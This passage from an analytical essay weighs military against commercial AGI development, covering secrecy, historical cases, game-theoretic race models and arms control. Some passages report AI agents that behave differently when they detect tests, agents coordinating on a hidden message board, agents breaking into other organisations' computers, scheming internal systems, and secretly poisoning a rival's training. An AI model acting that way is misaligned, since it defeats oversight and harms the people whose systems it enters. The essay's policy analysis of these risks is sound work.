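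Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives a reason to think that losing outside scrutiny harms safety work more than other work. Developers get more objective feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders who correct this optimism would therefore help safety research more than they would help make the system more capable.

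Secrecy also stops other teams from repeating a result and finding it wrong. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how British and German scientists both mismeasured graphite, a material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and gave up on it. The Americans told the British about the mistake. The Germans never discovered it and had to rely on scarce heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Publication does not always correct an error, however. Soviet scientists had published a correct measurement in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

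For two years the American programme did not consider using fast neutrons in a uranium bomb, although a bomb that relied on slow ones would have fizzled. British scientists, who were also working in secret, worked out that the bomb needed fast neutrons. An outside team with security clearance can therefore provide some of the scrutiny that open science provides, if its findings reach the people who need them. Lyman Briggs, who led the American committee, filed the key British report away and did not show it to the committee's scientists for about five months. They saw it after the physicist Mark Oliphant flew in from Britain to ask why nobody had replied.

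Compartmentalization can make such lapses routine. If one team knows that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and another team decides whether the tests are good enough, the project may have all the information it needs without anyone putting it together. Companies have this problem too, as OpenAI's slow discovery of its agents' message board showed.

A secret project would also be unlikely to disclose its accidents. Anthropic found its models' break-ins because OpenAI had announced one, but a defence ministry whose system attacked a foreign network during a test would have strong reasons not to tell even the victim. The ministry could still learn from companies' reports without sharing anything in return. If military projects replaced commercial ones, there would be no such reports.

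Finally, people who object need someone to appeal to. An engineer at a company can resign and speak to journalists, and California's law protects some whistleblowers. Going to the press about a classified project may be a crime. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret AGI project to bring in the president early, so that the White House will regard anyone who later raises an alarm as a traitor. Legislators could give an objector a hearing or cut off funding, but only if they knew about the project. The Manhattan Project's leaders tried to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding.

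Even a well-connected objector can fail to change a secret project. Leo Szilard, the physicist most associated with the push for atomic secrecy, petitioned the American government in 1945 to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bomb. The petition failed, and Szilard could not argue his case publicly without revealing that the bomb existed.

### What secrecy protects

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it reduces the time a leading developer can spend on safety without losing its lead. Suppose the developer needs six months to design and test controls after the rest of its AI is finished. If it is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, it can do this work and still be three months ahead. If the rival has the same code, a six-month pause gives the rival the lead.

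The controls might also weaken the system. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer could accept that only with a comfortable lead over its rivals. As more developers come close to having the best technology, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Theft could cause all these problems at once. Someone who stole the finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, could run it without repeating the research and remove any safeguards the developer had added. Bostrom notes that open code could also leave several laboratories with the same flaw in their systems if they all build on it, so having many AIs would provide less protection than it seems to.

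Developers can keep a model's weights secret and still share evidence about its safety. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. Kokotajlo wants to keep the weights away from terrorists but let the public know what the latest systems can do and let scientists study them.

A defence ministry would find it harder than a company to publish safety research. A report showing that a military AGI obeys a certain kind of forged order would help researchers fix the fault, but it would also show an enemy how to take control of the system. The ministry might share the report only with reviewers who have security clearance, which would preserve some scrutiny but exclude many of the world's experts, including nearly all the foreign ones.

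Secrecy doesn't always keep information from the rivals it is aimed at. According to Ord, the Soviets realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started disappearing from the journals. Klaus Fuchs later gave them details of the plutonium bomb's design. After the war, American officials removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second release of a public report, and the Soviets found the deleted sentence by comparing the two versions.

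Kokotajlo uses this history to argue that secrecy would keep an AGI project's dangers from the American public but not from the Chinese government. He once opposed openness because it might intensify the race, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. The atomic evidence is more mixed. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the American one, so spying did not eliminate the American lead. Szilard had also persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his good results with graphite, which may have helped keep the Germans from correcting their mistake. Four years would be plenty for the six-month safety project in Bostrom's example, but only if the developer chose to use its lead for safety work.

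### Systems that companies never release

Companies also keep secrets, and they may keep the most important ones when an AGI is new and only their own staff are using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) examines the danger that such a system could be scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals). Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically hears of a new ability three to nine months after it first exists, and expects this gap to grow as companies use AI to build better AI.

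Before its release, a commercial AGI would face little more outside scrutiny than a military one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a system, so regulators see least of the systems that are hardest to control. It also notes that internal systems often have special privileges. Companies that invite reviewers can still limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did by redacting parts of METR's work.

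The difference in outside scrutiny between company and military projects grows over time. A company usually has to release its model to make money, which lets thousands of outsiders test it, while a military can use its system for years without releasing it. However, if an AGI became uncontrollable within weeks of its creation, outside scrutiny would come too late in either case, and secrecy would add less to the danger than critics of military projects suppose.

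### Exemptions and classified review

The law widens the gap, because several of the main rules for AI exclude military systems:

- The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state or a company builds them. A system that also has civilian uses is still covered.
- The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as these comply with international law.
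- The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The White House budget office's April 2025 rules for federal agencies' use of AI left out national security systems, and the new state laws are aimed at companies.

Stix and Pistillo examined more than 20 legal texts and found that some of the wording could already cover systems a company uses only internally, under specific interpretations. A court or regulator might therefore be able to apply an existing law to a secret commercial AGI. Applying a law to a secret military AGI is much harder if the law explicitly exempts defence.

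Classified projects still face some examination. In the United States, the armed services and intelligence committees of Congress can question officials in closed hearings. Inspectors general investigate complaints within their departments, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has audited the Pentagon's AI work. But for the most sensitive programmes, the secretary of defence can restrict reports to the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees. These politicians could stop such a programme if they were worried, but they would struggle to tell whether a model was deceiving its testers.

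*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a shortage of the expertise needed even for today's AI weapons. Defence officials led the early attempts at regulation with little scientific input, and no binding standards govern how armed forces design, test or deploy these weapons. The paper also warns that classified funding could stop university laboratories from publishing, which would shrink the supply of independent experts a ministry might later want to consult.

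### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists on a secret military project have had to decide before whether their work might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons. Edward Teller asked whether an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse more nitrogen and eventually burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility.

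Hans Bethe, one of the group, did a calculation and found the idea incredibly unlikely. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that Teller later assigned Emil Konopinski to study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but he has not seen it. The version now available, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. Its reasoning may not exactly match what the scientists relied on before the test.

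The 1946 report compares the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A factor above 1 means that the fire goes out. As nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, the physicists made a pessimistic assumption based on the size of the nuclei. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at the highest, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

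The small margin, a factor of 1.6, applies at roughly 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), in a public article that March, put the temperature of air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, where the margin is far larger. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed nitrogen was even less likely to fuse than the physicists had assumed. Some of the experimenters were not directly told why the data were wanted.

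Manhattan Project scientists took seriously the danger that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not, but everyone who checked their work before the Trinity test worked for the project. Toby Ord remarks that a typical academic paper gets more external review, and that the scientists had a motive to believe the bomb was safe because their country wanted it. The 1946 report on the question notes an "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommends further work.

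The risk that the project's leaders were prepared to accept is also unclear. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about the decision. By Horgan's account, Buck wrote that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus reports instead that Compton would proceed only if the chance was below three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. The three-in-a-million limit is therefore poor evidence of how the project made its decision.

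A later accident shows that such calculations could go badly wrong. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954, Los Alamos scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons. The actual yield was about three times as high because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord points out that they had spent longer on this calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and knew more about the physics.

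Outside reviewers might have made the same mistake about lithium. In 1945 they would have had no better data on nitrogen, and the project already employed many of the leading nuclear physicists. Outsiders who later returned to the question confirmed the answer. After the physicist H. C. Dudley raised the alarm again in 1975, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory redid the analysis and concluded in 1979 that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb even if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen.

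The decision about AGI would probably be harder. The physicists could make pessimistic assumptions about every uncertain quantity and still show that the fire would go out. Nobody can yet do the same for the goals of an AGI, so its developers would have to rely more on judgement, and Bostrom expects outsiders to help most with that. Ord suggests remedies that a secret project could use, such as a second team that works separately and a "red team" that makes the strongest case for stopping.

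### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, but it was running a large secret programme to develop them.

Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless the victim quickly gets the right antibiotics. The Soviet military told no one what had happened, not even local health authorities, who might have saved more lives, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that they or their Russian successors denied a leak for ten years.

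Foreign governments suspected the truth much earlier. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, American intelligence analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. This evidence was suggestive but not conclusive.

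After the Soviet Union collapsed, outside scientists settled what had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed victims' families in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching from the plant to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The team published this evidence 15 years after the leak.

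Sverdlovsk is strong evidence that a military can put secrecy ahead of the lives of its own citizens, even after it knows about an accident. It also shows how secrecy can help a state break a treaty, which would matter for any future agreement to limit AGI. But secrecy did not cause the leak, and more openness might not have prevented it. Publishing the plant's methods could have helped others make anthrax weapons. A much narrower disclosure, telling the city's doctors which disease they were treating, was the most likely to have saved lives.

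The case also has no commercial counterpart. A private company that leaked anthrax might also have hidden the leak if it thought it could get away with it, but that would have been harder without control of the roads, the police and the newspapers. A state that lost control of an AGI would have the same advantages in hiding the loss.

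## Racing under the threat of war

A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety, but its leaders may not dare to if they think finishing second means being conquered. A company that loses the race to AGI may go bankrupt and lose its investors' money, but its engineers can find other jobs and still benefit from the winner's AGI. A government that loses to an enemy might lose its nuclear deterrent and then its independence. Many people therefore expect military developers to take greater risks than companies would to finish first.

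*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons. According to the paper, this would probably be safer than an arms race but could still end in catastrophe. We can't use mathematical models of races to calculate how much safer, because nobody can measure their inputs, but the models help to show what the difference depends on.

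### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of building a safe AI and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

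Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.7 scores 0.2, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.3. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and the one that skimps most on safety wins.

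Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

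- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team's own AI replaces a rival's that would have been equally safe.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

As long as safety is below that maximum, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves it.

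If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to s − Δ. It gets (1 − e) × s if it lets the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.5 without being overtaken if enmity is 0.2, but only 0.1 if enmity is 1.

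With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.2 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.2 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 44% | 67% | 54% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 19% | 67% | 39% | 67% |

These percentages are high because the model assumes that a winner with no precautions always causes a disaster, and because at μ = 1 a weak team can make up for any lack of skill by skimping on precautions. They are not forecasts, and the comparisons between columns are more informative. More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than skimping. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

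Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would help them. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity and μ.

The table supports part of the case against military development. Two governments that regard each other's victory as a disaster run a greater risk than five companies with an enmity of 0.2. But five companies with an enmity of 0.5 run at least as great a risk as the two governments, so a crowded commercial race could be as dangerous as a race between two enemies.

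### How much risk a team will accept

A smaller case shows how enmity affects a single decision. A team again values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e and disaster at 0. If it keeps its precautions, it wins with probability p. If it cuts them, it wins with a higher probability, q, but its own win then brings disaster with probability d. The two choices are worth:

- with precautions: p + (1 − p)(1 − e)
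- after the cut: q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − e)

The cut is worth more if:

d < e(q − p) ÷ q

If cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, a team with an enmity of 0.2 will accept up to a 5.7 percent chance that its own win brings disaster, and a team with an enmity of 1 will accept up to 28.6 percent. Because the team wins 70 percent of the time, the total chance of disaster is at most 4 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

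This assumes that the rival's win would be safe. If the rival's AI had a 20 percent chance of causing disaster, the first team's limit would rise from 5.7 to 10.3 percent, because losing would be worse for it. The second team's limit would stay the same, because a rival's win is worth nothing to it whether or not it is safe. So a company that thinks its competitors are reckless will accept a level of risk a little closer to what an enemy would accept.

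It also assumes that a win by the team would have been safe before the cut. If the team's AI already had a 10 percent chance of causing disaster, the limits would rise to 12.9 and 35.7 percent, but the cut could still add only 4 or 20 percentage points to the total chance of disaster.

The rival can cut safety too. Assume that a team's chance of winning falls to 0.3 if only the rival cuts, and returns to 0.5 if both do. The outcome then depends on how dangerous the cut is:

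| Enmity | Both sides cut safety | Each side does best by copying the other | Neither side cuts safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | d below 5.7% | d from 5.7% to 11.8% | d above 11.8% |
| 1 | d below 28.6% | d from 28.6% to 40% | d above 40% |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by cutting precautions, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. With an enmity of 1 and a 5 percent chance of disaster, the value of the race to each side falls from 0.5 to 0.475 if both cut precautions. In the middle column, both sides will keep their precautions if they trust each other to do so.

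More elaborate models have the same three ranges. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) considers a game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. The only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when the maximum chance of disaster is below about 52 percent, and for both to be safe when it is above about 92 percent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low, and might either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, they hold back, even though a disaster costs them only their future profits.

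### Whether states have more enmity than companies

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, name two sources of enmity, existing rivalry and how much the loser stands to lose. They presume that the United States would not have taken the same risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A slightly better fighter jet changes the balance of power so little that even bitter rivals have no strong reason to skimp on its safety. AGI could produce high enmity between the United States and China for both reasons.

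But fear of conquest produces an enmity close to 1 only if leaders consider conquest about as bad as extinction. Suppose a government values victory at 1, conquest at 0 and extinction at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and victory is 1, conquest is then worth 0.9, so the government's enmity is only 0.1. In the case above, it would accept a 2.9 percent chance of disaster, half the chance that a company with an enmity of 0.2 would accept.

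In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that governments reason this way. They assume, as is common in the study of international relations, that states put their own survival first. For such a state, human extinction is no worse than being at an enemy's mercy. Individual leaders may disagree. Katzke and Futerman quote Pearl Buck's disputed interview with Arthur Compton, in which he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

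Companies may also share their governments' fears. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of slowing geopolitical rivals. A company with these views might feel little hostility towards other American companies but be nearly as hostile as the Pentagon towards Chinese ones. Military and commercial racing would then differ less than the contrast between conquest and bankruptcy suggests.

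### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the result uncertain, because research involves luck. They add a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably a small lead produces a win. A team that scores 0.1 higher than its rival wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50.

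Skimping on safety is less tempting when a lead counts for little, so less decisive races are usually safer. Decisiveness also changes the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may drop their precautions to get ahead when they learn that they are close. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private below a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as the technology gets closer. If so, secrecy around a military AGI project would do the most harm early on, and might even help near the end of a close race.

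In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. This version seems more realistic for AGI, since people could lose control of the second-place project's system too.

A project that is behind may be especially dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a weak or only moderately hostile competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile competitor that is not far behind cuts corners to gain an advantage. A government with a strong AI industry and a powerful enemy could easily be in that position.

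Fudenberg and Koh add that firms find it harder to hold back together when each can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before the others respond. They wrote about companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A military that never releases its systems could hide its progress for much longer.

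### Two mistaken races

Governments have twice rushed to build weapons because they wrongly believed that an enemy was doing the same. The first case is the atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, and physicists such as Leo Szilard, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941.

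In June 1942 Germany decided against a comparable programme. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans kept racing Germany for three years after it had dropped out, and tested their bomb two months after it surrendered. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

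The second case is the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. With that many, they might have destroyed most of America's bombers on the ground. The United States began a rapid build-up of its own.

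In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 not to build a large force. Khrushchev had been bluffing, perhaps to discourage the Americans from competing. The United States kept building missiles after learning the truth, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

The Soviet biological weapons programme, which caused the Sverdlovsk leak, began partly because Soviet leaders made a similar mistake. They assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, although it had already ended its own programme.

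Fear of falling behind is sometimes justified. The Americans expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets did it in four. And in 1941 the scientists could not have known what Hitler would decide the next year. But these cases show that secrecy can let a false belief about an enemy last for years. Companies usually find out sooner how far ahead their competitors are, because competitors have to sell their products.

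A race to AGI could start from the same kind of mistake. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while the Pentagon's strategy already puts speed first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. An American crash programme meant to beat China could therefore cause China to start racing.

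### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman's argument in *The Manhattan Trap* starts from two assumptions that advocates of a race need. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational and know this. If both are true, they argue, a race would be extremely dangerous for three reasons:

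- An enemy that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- A system that can defeat every army would be deadly if its makers lost control of it. A decisive lead would also probably require very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy.

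Of the three dangers, only loss of control would be likely to cause extinction, but Katzke and Futerman use all three to argue that governments face a trust dilemma, like the middle column of the earlier table. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects the other to hold back therefore has no reason to race.

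With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other side will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections would not have to be perfect. But this threshold depends on how much the two sides value mutual restraint. If they valued it at 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be one half.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a rational government might still race. Suppose Washington thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. If Washington also considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building the system looks like the smaller risk. They reply that an agreement would lower the chance of China building one, so a great deal depends on whether an agreement is possible.

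*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a pause can be in a state's own interest. In its model, a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the gain from winning. If the loss is large enough, both states pause even without trusting each other. If it is smaller, they may need trust to pause, or they may race, especially if they are nearly level. There is also a range in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it, which would worry any government thinking of pausing first.

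Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe stops mattering once a race is under way. If a government is sure its enemy will soon deploy an AGI with a 30 percent chance of causing disaster, and its own AGI is equally dangerous, the chance of disaster is 30 percent whoever goes first, so the government compares only victory and defeat. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the resulting situations in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to lose more than they gain, and finds that this region grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

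Tan's conclusion is more compatible with Katzke and Futerman's than it seems. Tan assumes that the enemy is going ahead, while Katzke and Futerman ask how to stop both sides from reaching that point. Tan's conclusion does suggest that an agreement would have to come early. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after this summer's break-ins, which is mild evidence against that prediction, at least for companies.

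### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of sabotage could prevent a race. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so a state might not try to dominate the others with AI if it expects them to disable its project. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

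*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how such sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with a rival's model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. An attacker that secretly altered a model's training might produce a model that still works but is misaligned, which could be worse for everyone than not interfering.

Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project, and that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked one over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the threat would be least believable early in a project, when carrying it out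 would be safest.

It is also hard to know when to carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments might disagree about whether a project had gone too far. Katzke and Futerman add that spies who get into a project can steal its work and keep their own country in the race, while a country whose spies can't get in may decide that it has to attack.

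A military project would be an obvious target for sabotage, but a commercial one might not be much safer, because a foreign government worried about American superintelligence would probably assume that the US government could take control of any company that built it. The main difference is that a military developer would have stronger reasons to hide its work from attackers, and this secrecy would also hide the work from people looking for flaws.

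### Arms control

Governments can slow a race in ways that companies cannot. Companies that try to slow down together risk antitrust suits, while governments can sign treaties and force their own companies to comply. Governments can also check on each other with satellites, spies and inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting nuclear arms in 1972, after two decades of racing to build them. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that most countries able to build nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Argentina, have chosen not to race for them.

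Such agreements are still uncommon. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who blame the difficulty of inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets. Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and neither armies nor economies already depend on it. General AI meets neither condition, because the same model can write advertisements and plan attacks.

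Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to control because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. That argument has weakened since 2024. Companies now build huge data centres for ordinary commercial products, so observers can learn little from a satellite picture about what a data centre's owner is training. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder still if developers could spread training over many sites or use fewer chips.

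Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the country leading a race share other discoveries with a competitor that promises not to pursue the dangerous technology. Countries without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power on similar terms. The agreement can be self-enforcing if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, but this condition is harder to meet when the rewards of winning the race are high.

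Arms control is a reason to involve governments, but not to have their armed forces build AGI. Washington and Beijing could sign a treaty that limits what companies do, and foreign inspectors would probably find it easier to enter a company's data centre than one on a military base. A treaty without good inspection could make things worse if one side cheated, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons.

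### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. If neither side was bluffing, that would help to prevent another mistake like the missile gap, when Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force.

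Before the September meetings, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). The two countries then agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China Daily called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

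Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later but did not sign a formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI and to hold the next round of talks in November.

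None of these announcements limits how fast either country can develop AI or lets one inspect the other's data centres, so they do little to remove the reasons for racing. A communication channel could still prevent an unintended war. If a Chinese or American model broke into the other country's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, the victim might mistake it for a deliberate attack unless somebody could call and explain.

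## The argument that armed forces are more careful about losing control

A government may start with more precautions than a company does, even if fear of an enemy gives it reasons to cut them. Armed forces have kept nuclear weapons since 1945 without causing an accidental nuclear explosion, while AI companies' models broke into several organisations' computers in the first seven months of this year. If the difference comes from how armed forces think about control, a defence ministry might build AGI more safely than a company would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies partly on a similar trust in the chain of command when he argues for a government AGI project.

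### Four premises

Armed forces exist to apply force under command. A unit that opens fire without orders has failed even if it hits the enemy, so officers learn early that control matters as much as firepower. But officers know how to control people, who fear punishment and mostly want their own side to win, and a misaligned AGI might do neither. Commanders also delegate when events move too fast for them, and an AGI would make many decisions faster than any commander could follow.

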